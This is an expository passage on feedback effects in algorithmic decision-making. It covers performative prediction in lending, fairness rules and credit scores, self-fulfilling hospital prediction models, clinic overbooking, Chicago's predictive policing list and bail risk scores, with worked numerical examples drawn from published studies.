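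Feedback can also reduce bias. Pagan and colleagues simulated an online platform with 1,000 users in two groups. The platform recommended an item to users it expected to like it. In one version, the platform began by underestimating one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Making recommendations gave it better information about what people clicked on, and the error disappeared. In another version, however, users who got no recommendation left, and new users tended to come from whichever group was larger. The group that was initially less interested in the item shrank from 504 users to 89.

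### Accurate predictions in a world the model helped make

A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that a published economic forecast would alter the economy and so invalidate itself. Later economists replied by proving that if the outcome responds smoothly to the forecast, at least one forecast can influence events and still come true.

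Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the idea into machine learning with a new measure of a model's error, the performative risk:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z is drawn from D(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's settings, and D(θ) is the population that results when an institution uses that model to make decisions. Z is one person from that population, with their features and outcome. ℓ is the size of the model's error on that person, and E means the average. Ordinary machine learning assumes the population stays the same whichever model the institution picks.

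Because θ appears twice, a model can achieve a low error either by fitting the existing population well or by pushing people towards outcomes that are easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a review also titled *Performative Prediction*, call the first learning and the second steering.

A coin-flip example from Perdomo and colleagues can be adapted to lending. Suppose 60% of borrowers in one group and 40% in another would repay at a standard interest rate. The lender then sets rates by predicted repayment. For every 10 percentage points a prediction is above 50%, the loan gets cheaper and the true chance of repayment rises by 3 points. For every 10 points below 50%, the loan gets more expensive and the chance falls by 3 points.

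The lender's first model predicts repayment rates of 60% and 40%, and the new interest rates move actual repayment to 63% and 37%. A model retrained on those results predicts 63% and 37%, which moves repayment to 63.9% and 36.1%. The figures settle at about 64.3% and 35.7%, where retraining produces the same model. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable.

At that point every record is true, the file covers both groups fully, and the predictions match the outcomes. But the gap between the groups has grown from 20 points to almost 29, and the weaker group pays more for its loans and defaults more often. An auditor who had only the lender's current data would find no error. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data that a stable model produces are consistent with its predictions.

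A lender that cared only about accuracy could widen the gap further. If it predicted repayment rates of 75% and 25%, the actual rates would be 67.5% and 32.5%. Each prediction would be off by 7.5 percentage points, but repayment in each group would be less uncertain, and the average squared error would fall slightly, from 0.230 to 0.225.

The example settles because only 30% of any change in the predictions carries over to the next round. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the model's influence on people is weak enough and the error measure has a suitable shape. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) extends this to models that influence outcomes very strongly. If part of the link between features and outcomes does not depend on the model, suitably restrained retraining converges towards the direction of that part. In the lending example,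 the direction would be right because the first group really is more likely to repay, but the lender is partly responsible for the size of the difference.

These theorems don't address whether people end up better off. The basic framework also assumes that a given model always leads to the same population, no matter when the institution uses it. That assumption fits credit histories poorly, because they build up over years.

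Predictions can also prevent what they forecast. Drivers avoid a road that an app predicts will be busy, and doctors predict an illness in order to stop it. But a prediction affects the outcome only if somebody acts on it, and Plainfield's police, according to their officials, never acted on theirs. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, is therefore too broad in saying that predictions are performative whenever they concern people.

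### When a loan helps the borrower

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked what happens to borrowers' credit scores after a lender adopts a fairness rule. If ρ is a borrower's chance of repaying, c₊ the points gained by repaying and c₋ the points lost by defaulting (a negative number), the expected change in the score is:

Δ = c₊ρ + c₋(1 − ρ)

If repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, the expected change is 75ρ − 150(1 − ρ), or 225ρ − 150, where ρ is the probability of repayment. This is positive only if ρ is above two-thirds, so a loan to someone with a lower probability of repayment will on average lower that person's score.

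Suppose a default costs the lender four times as much as a repaid loan earns. If the profit on a repaid loan is 1 and the probability of repayment is ρ, the lender's expected profit is ρ − 4(1 − ρ), or 5ρ − 4, which is positive only when ρ is above four-fifths.

| Chance of repayment | Expected change in the borrower's score | Lender's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −15 | −1.0 |
| 70% | +7.5 | −0.5 |
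| 80% | +30 | 0 |
| 90% | +52.5 | +0.5 |

Even with perfect predictions, a lender that maximises profit therefore turns away everyone between 67% and 80%, although a loan would on average improve their scores. The cut-off also gives borrowers some protection, because it rules out loans that are likely to hurt them.

Suppose the lender must also approve the same share of each group. In an invented disadvantaged group of 100 applicants, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 75% chance and 60 have a 50% chance. The lender first approves the applicants most likely to repay.

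| Share of the group approved | Average change in score across the group |
|---|---|
| 20% (the lender's own choice) | +10.5 |
| 40% | +14.25 |
| 70% | +3.0 |
| 80% | −0.75 |

If the rule raises approvals to 40%, the group gains, because the extra loans go to people with a 75% chance of repaying. At a 70% approval rate, the rule leaves the group worse off than if the lender had pursued profit alone. At 80%, the average score is lower than if the lender had made no loans.

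Under an equal-approval rule, the lender picks the single approval rate that is most profitable overall, so the outcome depends partly on the sizes of the groups. When the disadvantaged group is small, the larger group has more effect on total profit, so the shared rate is closer to the one that would be most profitable for the larger group alone. The rule is therefore more likely to set the approval rate too high for a small disadvantaged group.

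Liu and colleagues tested this with about 300,000 American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the lender four times what a repayment earned, the equal-approval rule lowered the average score of Black borrowers. Equality of opportunity, which requires equal approval rates among people who would repay, did not lower it, and changed scores about as much as profit maximisation did. When a default cost ten times what a repayment earned, even the equal-approval rule no longer lowered the average, because the lender needed a 91% chance of repayment to break even and so kept the shared approval rate low.

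Equality of opportunity is not always the safer rule, however. Liu and colleagues prove that it can also lead a lender to approve fewer people from the disadvantaged group than it would without a rule. This can happen if the disadvantaged group is so unequal internally that the lender already approves a larger share of that group's good borrowers than of the other group's.

If the lender underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores, it makes too few loans to that group, so a rule that raises approvals is more likely to help. Correcting this error in the data could therefore turn an equal-approval rule from helpful to harmful.

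Liu and colleagues suggest dropping both fairness rules and choosing the cut-off that most improves the group's scores, subject to a limit on the lender's lost profit. In the invented group, a high enough limit would give the 40% approval rate. This technical repair changes only how the lender uses its predictions. It also requires knowing how a loan affects a borrower. The values of 75 and 150 are assumptions, and the calculation measures welfare by credit score. A borrower who buys a car to get to work might be better off even with a lower score.

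### When a fairer rule is also cheaper for the lender

In Liu's model, loans below the lender's break-even point lose money, so helping more borrowers always costs the lender something. But borrowers who repay may come back as better customers. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) ask in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* when this makes a fairer lending rule better for both lender and borrowers.

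At the 4-to-1 ratio, a loan to an applicant with an 80% chance of repaying breaks even. If the applicant repaid and their chance of repaying again rose to 90%, the next loan would earn the lender 0.5 on average. If they defaulted, the lender would reject their next application and lose nothing more. Approving the first loan would therefore be worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 in the next round, while rejecting it would be worth nothing. Approval also has future value for applicants slightly below 80%, whom a lender that looks only at current profit would reject.

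Valdrighi and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In their model, the lender gives fairness a weight between 0 and 1 and profit the rest, then chooses the best cut-off for each group on existing data. They first measure fairness by the burden on the worse-off group, such as its rejection rate. The theorem applies if approving a break-even applicant from that group leaves the applicant cheaper to serve than rejection would. In that case, for every fairness weight in some low range starting at zero, a higher weight would make the lender, the worse-off group or both better off in the next round without making either worse off.

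This depends on several assumptions:

- A higher score always means a higher chance of repayment.
- Lending moves people's scores but does not change how likely someone with a given score is to repay.
- A rejection never raises a score.
- The same people apply again, and the lender keeps the same cut-offs.
- The lender may use a different cut-off for each group, which the law may forbid.

The result is weaker if fairness means equal burdens, because the lender can then narrow the gap by rejecting more people from the advantaged group. The lender's gain on one group has to exceed its loss on the other, and the disadvantaged group must not overtake the advantaged one.

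In a simulation with real credit scores, a repayment added 75 points and a default took away 150. Every fairness weight below about 0.19 was a mistake in this sense. At that weight, the cut-off for Black applicants fell from a score of about 655 to about 580, while the cut-off for white applicants did not change. When a repayment added 150 points instead, the cut-off for Black applicants fell to about 550. With the equal-burdens measure, however, the lender did best by ignoring fairness, because white applicants were the large majority and the rule made the lender reject some profitable white applicants.

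The comparison counts only what happens after people's scores have changed, so it leaves out the money the lender loses in the first round by approving people below its break-even point. The omission hardly matters for a small change in the cut-off, since those loans almost break even. It could matter a good deal for a drop from 655 to 580, so the theorem supports slightly more generous lending better than it supports the particular cut-offs in the simulation.

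A lender's results can improve while its borrowers become worse off. Valdrighi and colleagues also simulated a lender that measured its success by accuracy, so rejecting a borrower who would have repaid counted as an error. In this simulation, repaying a loan did not raise a borrower's credit score, so scores could only fall. As the lender approved more Black applicants with a poor chance of repaying, many defaulted and their scores dropped. The lender could then correctly reject them, which improved its accuracy. A lender that measured its success by profit saw no improvement.

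### Withholding treatment after a poor forecast

A hospital can make its predictions more accurate in a similar way. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients near the end of life. Because the treatment has side effects, the centre decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. It trains a model on its past records to predict who will survive for six months. The model predicts poor survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the centre has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it helped.

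The table illustrates this example with invented numbers for 100 patients of each type. AUC again measures how often the model ranks a survivor above a patient who died, with ties counted as half. For a model with only two possible scores, AUC equals the average of the third and fourth rows.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
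| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours | 60% | 75% |
| Share of deaths that were from fast-growing tumours | 60% | 67% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the model appears to have improved. It separates the two types of patients better because withholding treatment has widened the gap between their survival rates.

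van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after doctors start to use it. They prove that this happens whenever doctors treat the patients with the higher predicted chance of an outcome and the treatment never makes that outcome less likely for either type. The model is harmful if doctors withdraw a treatment from patients it helps or give it to patients it hurts. Both conditions hold in the radiotherapy example. Neither depends on how accurate the model was beforehand, so a hospital cannot rule out the problem by testing the model on old records, however good they are.

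A higher AUC can also mean that patients are better off. If the centre had given nobody radiotherapy before, then began giving it to patients with a good forecast and it helped them, the AUC would rise because those patients were living longer. A hospital therefore needs to know how it treated patients before in order to interpret a change in AUC.

| Treatment before the model | Who gets treatment now | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
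|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Patients with a good forecast | Harm | Benefit |
| Nobody | Patients with a good forecast | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| Nobody | Patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

These rules come from a very simple setting with only two types of patient, an unchanging mix of patients, and doctors who previously treated either everyone or nobody. Van Amsterdam and colleagues did not prove that the rules hold when doctors were already treating some patients and not others, as they usually are. Within the simple setting, though, plausible treatment effects were enough to produce harmful policies, some of which raised the AUC by more than 0.1 in the calculations.

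This becomes a fairness problem when patients with poor forecasts belong to a group that has received worse care. An accurate model will predict worse outcomes for that group because its past outcomes were worse. If doctors then withhold an effective treatment because it seems futile, they add to the disadvantage, and the next set of records seems to justify their decision. This differs from using costs to stand in for health needs, because the model predicts survival, which is what doctors care about.

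In the radiotherapy example, a calibration check, which compares predicted rates with actual ones, would detect the problem. The model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, but only 20% did. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has not changed patients' outcomes, because it either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference.

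### Retraining after care has changed

Hospitals often respond to poor calibration by retraining the model. In the radiotherapy example, the retrained model would predict 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, the centre would go on withholding treatment from them, and 20% would survive. The model would then be calibrated, with an AUC of 0.71, so the harm would continue without the poor calibration that had signalled it. The model would also be performatively stable, meaning that further retraining would not change it.

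Retraining can also undo a model's benefits. Suppose that 30% of high-risk patients and 10% of low-risk patients have a heart attack, and that a drug halves the risk. The hospital gives the drug to anyone with a predicted risk above 20%. Heart attacks among high-risk patients fall to 15%. A model retrained on these outcomes could predict a 15% risk for those patients, which is below the threshold, so they would no longer get the drug. The original model's AUC also drops from 0.66 to 0.56, because the two groups now have similar outcomes. A manager who looked only at the AUC might withdraw a model that was preventing heart attacks.

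If the hospital instead retrains on the new records and ignores who took the drug, the model will predict a 15% risk for the high-risk patients. That is below the 20% cut-off, so they stop getting the drug and their risk returns to 30%. After the next retraining, the model predicts 30% and they get the drug again. This cycle never settles, because a small change in a prediction near the cut-off can cause a large change in treatment. The convergence theorem from Perdomo and colleagues does not apply here, since it requires small changes in a model to have small effects on people.

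This is an extreme version of the problem, since real doctors would probably not stop an effective drug just because a model's estimate had fallen. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley et al., 2021), which van Amsterdam and colleagues cite, examines the problem in more depth for repeated updates.

Better data and a better model could help in both examples. If the hospital recorded who received each treatment, it could predict how a patient would fare with and without that treatment, instead of predicting the outcome under usual care. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend such models. The radiotherapy centre would then see that the treatment raised survival from 20% to 40% for fast-growing tumours and did nothing for slow-growing ones.

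This is evidence against the strong version of the argument about use, since the harm would disappear while the model's purpose stayed the same. But the centre could not build such a model from its original records, however carefully it cleaned them, because it had given every patient radiotherapy. It would need evidence from elsewhere, such as a clinical trial, about what happens to patients without radiotherapy.

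### Measurements outside the models

Most of the evidence on these effects comes from proofs and simulations. Liu et al. and Valdrighi et al. used real credit scores but assumed the effects of repayment and default. Perdomo et al. likewise combined a real dataset with an assumed response to the model. The radiotherapy case is hypothetical, although its medical assumptions are realistic.

Some doctors use forecasts in a way that could cause this harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues give the example of small cell lung cancer, where prognostic scores such as the Manchester score are meant to spare patients with a poor forecast from aggressive treatment. That may well be right if the treatment would not help them, but a high AUC cannot show whether it would, because the AUC would be much the same either way.

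In 2021, Wong and co-authors tested a widely used model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on hospital patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that such results should be re-examined. A model may seem to perform poorly because it does not work well in a new hospital, or because staff acted on its warnings and prevented some of the cases it predicted. Accuracy figures alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

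Jabri measured this more directly in policing and found that serious crime fell in the boxes shown to officers. This suggests that giving officers the forecasts prevented some of the predicted crime, though it does not establish what would happen after years of retraining.

Lenders could also measure how their decisions affect people. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) presents a method that learns the effect of a loan from past cases instead of assuming a formula for it. Those cases record what happened to people after an earlier model's predictions, using any measurable outcome, such as a person's savings rate. A lender using this method would have to track its applicants' finances for some time after each decision, and ordinary repayment records do not contain that information.

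For hospitals, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly assigns which doctors or care teams can use the model. Comparing patients before and after a hospital adopts a model is less reliable, because other treatments and policies may change at the same time. In the radiotherapy example, a trial would show 20 more deaths per 200 patients whose doctors followed the model, even though the model's AUC rose.

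## What a score is used for, and who acts on it

When a model predicts that a patient will probably miss an appointment, the clinic can book a second patient into the same slot, or it can phone the first one and offer a lift. Both responses use the same forecast and records. Double-booking means a longer wait if the first patient does turn up, while the offer of a lift makes it easier for that patient to get there.

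### Two patients in one slot

Clinics, like airlines, overbook because empty places cost money. *Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2019) studied the practice using data from a large specialty clinic where Black patients missed appointments more often than other patients.

A prediction model in the scheduling software estimates each patient's chance of turning up. An optimiser then assigns slots to minimise a weighted sum of the patients' waiting time, the doctor's idle time and the doctor's overtime. The best schedule by that measure puts the patients least likely to turn up in shared slots or in the slots right after them.

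Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues illustrate this with five patients and four half-hour slots in *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* (2022). The table adapts their example, with invented chances of turning up. The waits are averages for patients who do turn up.

| Patient | Chance of turning up | Slot | Average wait | Average wait if A and D swap slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (not Black) | 90% | 9:00 | 0 min | 7.5 min |
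| B (Black) | 50% | 9:30 | 7.5 min | 7.5 min |
| C (Black) | 50% | 9:30 | 7.5 min | 7.5 min |
| D (Black) | 50% | 10:00 | 7.5 min | 0 min |
| E (not Black) | 90% | 10:30 | 3.75 min | 6.75 min |

If B and C both come, one of them waits half an hour and so does D. Patient E waits only if B, C and D all come. The Black patients therefore wait 7.5 minutes on average and the others about 2, although every forecast is correct. Swapping A and D changes the averages to 5 minutes for the Black patients and 7 for the others. But it raises the total expected waiting time from about 15 minutes to 20, because the patients scheduled after the shared slot are then almost certain to turn up. An optimiser that minimises only the total waiting time will keep the first schedule.

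In the clinic's data, standard scheduling made Black patients wait about 30% longer than other patients. Samorani and colleagues tried several remedies, and Shanklin and colleagues report how each affected the gap and the schedule's overall quality.

| Schedule | Extra wait for Black patients | Loss of schedule quality |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | about 30% | none |
| Give every patient the same chance of turning up | none | 14% |
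| Leave postcode, job and marital status out of the forecast | 10% | 4% |
| Minimise the wait of the individuals who would wait longest | 8% | 4% |
| Minimise the wait of the racial group that would wait longest | not significant | 1% |

In the third row, the data were cleaned by removing proxies for race, which closed about two-thirds of the gap. The rest remained because a patient's history of missed visits also correlates with race, and dropping that history would deprive the clinic of one of its more obvious predictors. In the last row, the forecasts stayed the same but the optimiser used them differently, which almost eliminated the gap with very little loss to the clinic.

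This is good evidence that the harm came mainly from the use of the forecasts, though it comes from simulations and one clinic's records, not a live waiting room. The remedy is also hard to copy elsewhere. Shanklin and colleagues note that American law regulates the explicit use of race in housing, lending and hiring, but not in health care. A bank that wanted to apply the same remedy might have to settle for something like the fourth row.

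### Phoning the patients instead

None of those schedules makes anyone more likely to see a doctor. Shannon Harris, one of the researchers, said in INFORMS's *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021) that transport problems make some Black patients miss appointments, and that the software then penalises them for it.

MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, used a similar forecast to decide whom to help. Its model, which did not use race, estimated each patient's chance of missing a visit. Between January and September 2022, schedulers phoned a random selection of the patients whose chance was at least 15% and offered transport or a remote appointment to those who mentioned an obstacle. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Case Western Reserve, MetroHealth researchers use AI to improve access to clinics* (2023), Black patients who got a call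 had a 36% lower no-show rate than Black patients who did not.

Random selection makes this a fair comparison, but 36% is a surprisingly large effect for a phone call. In a randomised trial of text reminders guided by a model, no-shows fell by only about 9%. The Cleveland result also cannot show how much of the benefit came from the transport rather than the reminder.

Offering free rides may not help patients keep their appointments. The review *Effect of interventions for non-emergent medical transportation* covers a trial that offered rides to 394 patients on Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and compared them with 392 others. Both groups missed about 36.5% of their appointments. Fewer than a third of the patients who answered the phone had taken a ride. In an earlier pilot, by contrast, the share of appointments kept rose from 54% to 68% among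 patients offered rides and fell in the comparison group, but the pilot had a different design from the trial.

Patients may often miss appointments for simple reasons. When the University of Pennsylvania's health system surveyed 186 patients who had missed visits, the most common reason, given by only 22%, was that they had not known about the appointment (*Automated calls added to SMS reminders reduce missed appointments among high-risk patients*). No single remedy would therefore reach most of them. A no-show score predicts who is likely to miss a visit but not why, so a clinic that wants to help has to find out the reasons separately.

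The two uses could also push later forecasts in opposite directions. Shanklin and colleagues warn that patients who get worse service may find care harder to reach or less worth seeking, which would raise their predicted risk. Successful outreach would lower it. Nobody seems to have measured either effect over several rounds of retraining.

### Chicago's list of people at risk

In March 2013, the Chicago police gave district commanders the Strategic Subject List, an example of person-based predictive policing. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the first version, which named 426 people.

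The model estimated a person's risk of being murdered from only two inputs, both drawn from records of people whom police had arrested together. The first was the number of the person's fellow arrestees who had later become homicide victims. The second was the number of victims among those arrestees' own fellow arrestees. The formula gave recent links more weight.

The department gave commanders no specific guidance on how to respond to a forecast that someone may be murdered, though such a forecast seems to call for protection. In 7 of the 22 districts, commanders sent officers to contact listed people, usually at home. In 10 districts, officers were to approach listed people if they noticed them, and the other 5 districts did some of both. In one district, the commander and a non-profit representative tried something closer to help by visiting people to warn them of the danger. At the meetings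 where commanders answered for their results, more than two-thirds of the presentations the researchers watched did not mention the list. Some of the advice from senior officers was to look for ways to detain listed people for longer.

Over the next year, people on the list were neither more nor less likely to be shot or killed than similar people who were not on it, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Saunders and colleagues suggest that some officers had used the list to find suspects for unsolved shootings. If so, a prediction that people would be victims led police to treat them as offenders.

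That explanation is plausible but not certain. The department refused to choose people at random, so the researchers had to build a comparison group from others with similar scores and arrest histories. Police had also used their own intelligence to decide which high scorers went on the list. They may have picked people they already suspected, and statistical adjustment cannot fully correct for suspicions that were not in the data.

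The researchers found no effect on the city's murder rate either. Monthly homicides were lower after the list appeared, but the decline had begun months earlier. Only about 1% of the 405 people murdered in the following year were on the list, so a benefit could hardly have shown up in citywide figures.

### What the inspector found

The list grew much longer after the pilot, and by July 2018, 399,412 people had a score. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) examined the last two of the six versions. Those two predicted whether, within 18 months, someone would be "party to violence", meaning the victim or the offender in a shooting.

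Some of the problems were ordinary data faults. The department did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. Some people's ages were missing, and some files listed criminal activity after the person's death. The model also counted arrests that never led to a conviction, so an acquitted person could have a higher score because of the charge. The inspector recommended cleaning and checking the data, which would have been worthwhile.

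Cleaner data would not have settled what the score was for. The police department used it to help choose people for visits that connected them with social services. District commanders could also use it as one of ten criteria for a programme that sought tougher prosecution of repeat offenders. Even the visits could harm people, because under the department's rules someone who had received one might face harsher charges after a later arrest. A score that combines the risk of being shot with the risk of shooting someone gives an officer no basis for choosing between protection and prosecution.

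Only people whom police had arrested in the previous four years got scores. Someone arrested for a non-violent misdemeanour got a score, but someone with a gunshot wound and no arrest record did not, and so got no offer of help through that route.

Officers also misread the scores. One commander thought that about 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but the department's own data showed that 16.3% were confirmed gang members. All sworn officers could look up the scores, and from March 2015 the scores appeared in arrest reports, which outside agencies could read. The Chicago Office of Inspector General found no system for monitoring how anyone used the scores.

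These arrangements could have created a feedback loop, because the later models counted arrests for violence and weapons offences. The inspector did not test for this, and the long gap between updates would have slowed any such loop. The department ended the programme on 1 November 2019.

### A job and therapy for men at risk

READI Chicago, which began in 2017, offered men at high risk of gun violence an 18-month job and cognitive behavioural therapy, which trains people to notice and change the thinking behind their reactions. An algorithm identified some of the men from police records, and others were referred by outreach workers or on leaving jail or prison. *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of the programme with 2,456 men.

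The men referred were in real danger. The control group had 11 shooting or homicide victimisations per 100 men over 20 months. About 55% of the men offered a place started the programme, a respectable share given their difficult circumstances.

The researchers had chosen in advance to judge the programme by an index of three measures of serious violence, and the index showed no statistically significant change. One of the three, arrests for shootings and homicides, fell by 65%, but after correction for testing several outcomes the p-value was 0.13, so a difference that large could fairly easily have arisen by chance.

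The results were stronger for men whom outreach workers had referred, a subgroup the researchers had also specified in advance. These men's arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79% and their victimisations by 43%, and both results remained significant after correction. The benefit was concentrated among the referred men whom the algorithm also rated as high risk. The outreach workers may have known which men were ready to accept help, information that police records do not contain.

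As in the hospital care programme, the people at greatest risk are not always the ones who would benefit most. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) gives the example of two students who are equally likely to drop out of college, one because the work is too hard and the other to start a company. Tutoring would help only the first.

READI and the police list are hard to compare directly because they used different models and selected different people, and only READI had a randomised trial. Together, they still show that police records can help direct offers of work as well as visits from officers. An unsuccessful job offer costs money but does not put anyone under suspicion.

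### The same score in different counties

Whoever receives a score may also respond to it differently for different people. In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consult a risk score when they decided on bail, and the reform helped white defendants more than Black defendants. Megan Stevenson's 2018 study, in a passage that Narayanan quotes, attributes the difference to judges in mostly white rural counties relaxing their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban ones, not to a biased score. Within any one county, releases rose about equally for both groups.

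An invented example shows how that produces a statewide gap. Suppose a rural county has 900 white and 100 Black defendants, an urban county has 500 of each, and judges in both counties release 60% of each group. After the reform, the rural judges release 80% of each group and the urban judges 65%. Statewide, the release rate is now about 75% for white defendants and 67.5% for Black defendants. Each judge has treated the two groups alike, and the score may be fair, but a gap of about 7 percentage points has opened.

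An auditor who checked only the score would miss this gap. More consistent use of the score across counties might close it, but cleaner data would not.

Kentucky recommended release without money bail for defendants with low or moderate risk scores, but judges could overrule the recommendation. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright found that judges did so more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. This does not necessarily contradict Stevenson's finding of equal changes within counties, because Albright studied the type of bail that judges set, and a defendant who pays money bail also goes free.

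Court records can't show whether the judges knew something relevant that wasn't recorded. An experiment can rule that out by controlling what people see. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people recruited online to predict the behaviour of defendants awaiting trial, and showed some of them a risk score. The participants who saw the score made worse predictions than the score alone. Seeing it also raised their estimates of risk more for Black defendants and lowered them more for white defendants. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the size of the effect may not carry over to judges. But the experiment shows that people can add racial bias in how they use a score.

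### Compared with what?

People who misuse scores would not necessarily decide more fairly without them. Judges had to decide on bail before scores were available, and Amsterdam's caseworkers had biases of their own. A critic of a model has to show that it does worse than the people it would replace or advise.

The best-known evidence in favour of models comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), a study of bail decisions in New York City. The study simulated a policy in which an algorithm ranked defendants by risk and the court jailed those ranked highest. As Narayanan quotes the results, the policy could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime, while also reducing racial disparities. "Crime" here mainly means failing to return to court, the risk that New York law required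 judges to consider.

To deal with selective labels, the researchers used similar defendants whom judges had released to estimate whether jailed defendants would have come back to court. They checked this approach by comparing judges who were assigned broadly similar cases but differed greatly in leniency. The algorithm chose additional people to jail from among those the lenient judges had released, until the total number jailed matched a stricter judge's. Its choices prevented more failures to return to court than the stricter judges' choices did.

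This makes it hard to defend unaided judgment as the safe option. However, the simulation assumed that the court would follow the algorithm's recommendations, and all of the gain comes from cases in which the algorithm and the judge disagree. If a judge follows the recommendation in 90 cases out of 100 but would have made the same decision in those 90 anyway, the tool has changed nothing, despite a compliance rate of 90%.

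Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that Kentucky's risk assessment reform changed how judges set bail but only slightly increased releases, and that the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose. The simulated gains for New York are better read as an upper limit on what a tool might achieve than as a forecast of what a court would gain by using one.

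Forcing judges to follow the score would also have drawbacks. According to Narayanan, judges often overrule scores for moral reasons that the designers left out, such as the lesser culpability of young defendants. A young defendant may be more likely to reoffend and still deserve more leniency, so an override can improve the decision even when it makes the prediction less accurate. Some judges also predicted better than the algorithm in a 2023 study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang. When they overruled it, 10% of judges outperformed it, apparently by using information it lacked. The other 90% did not, which is a strong argument for reviewing at least some overrides.

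### How much risk could justify jail?

A more accurate risk ranking does not determine the cutoff for jailing someone. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues left judges and society to decide how to weigh crime against jailing. Stevenson and Sandra Mayson tried to measure this tradeoff in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* (2022), with a survey that asked people to choose between being the victim of a particular crime and spending a given time in jail.

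The answers can give a threshold. Suppose people consider a robbery as bad as D days in jail, and a court is thinking of detaining someone for T days. Let p be the chance that the person would commit a robbery in that time if released. Detention prevents more harm than it causes only if:

p × D > T, or p > T / D

If a robbery is as bad as 30 days in jail (an invented figure), detaining someone for three days is justified only when the chance that they would commit a robbery in those three days is above 10%. Detaining them for 30 days would not be justified even if they were certain to commit one.

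Stevenson and Mayson's respondents considered even short stays in jail very harmful. The two researchers concluded that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention, and that no existing tool could identify people who posed such a risk. If they are right, a court with a better ranking should use it to jail fewer people, as in the simulation that cut jailing by 41.9%, rather than to select more carefully while jailing the same number.

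Their conclusion depends on counting a day in jail as equally bad for a defendant and for anyone else. They defend this because the law presumes people innocent before trial and forbids punishing them. Survey respondents may also misjudge what jail or a robbery would be like, and Narayanan, who admires the method, accepts that different assumptions could give different results. A reader who thinks a defendant's liberty should count for less would set a lower threshold, but would have to defend that choice openly because it isn't part of any score.

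## Changing the system around the model

A court that raised its threshold for detention would change how it uses a risk score without altering the data or the model. Institutions can also test a model's long-run effects before they adopt it, rebuild the process around it, or stop using it. Lawmakers can restrict some uses.

### Simulating the effects before launch

Most fairness tests check a model at a single point in time, so they miss harm that builds up as its decisions change people or records. *FairSense* (Yining She, Sumon Biswas and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that assesses fairness further into the future.

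The developer gives the tool a fairness measure, a list of choices the institution controls, and a list of uncertain facts about the world. A lender controls its approval rule, for example, but may not know how many points a default takes off a credit score. For each combination of choices and possible facts, the tool simulates a series of decisions. Each round of decisions changes the simulated population, partly at random, before the next round begins. The tool repeats the run until the average result is stable. It then uses regression to find which choices and facts explain most of the variation in unfairness.

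The researchers tried it on three systems, using data and assumptions from earlier studies.

| Simulated system | Combinations | Unfairness measured | What explained most of the variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 768 | Gap in approval rates between Black and white applicants | The lender's approval rule (77%) |
| Opioid risk scores | 168 | Gap in average risk score between men and women | The type of model (97%) |
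| Predictive policing | 105 | Uneven allocation of hotspots between districts | The share of crime discovered outside hotspots (69%) |

In the policing simulation, average unfairness rose from 0.7% to 21.5%. It rose less when police learned of more crime outside the hotspots, much as victims' reports weaken the feedback loop in the urn model. The researchers suggest sending some officers outside the hotspots, but they did not test that policy directly. They varied the rates at which police discover crime inside and outside the hotspots separately, as if a department could find more crime elsewhere without moving officers.

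The lending result needs more caution. The researchers conclude that a lender maximising profit is fairer in the long run than one that equalises approval rates among people who would repay. Their measure was the largest increase in the gap from its starting level:

MaxInc = max F(s) − F(s₁)

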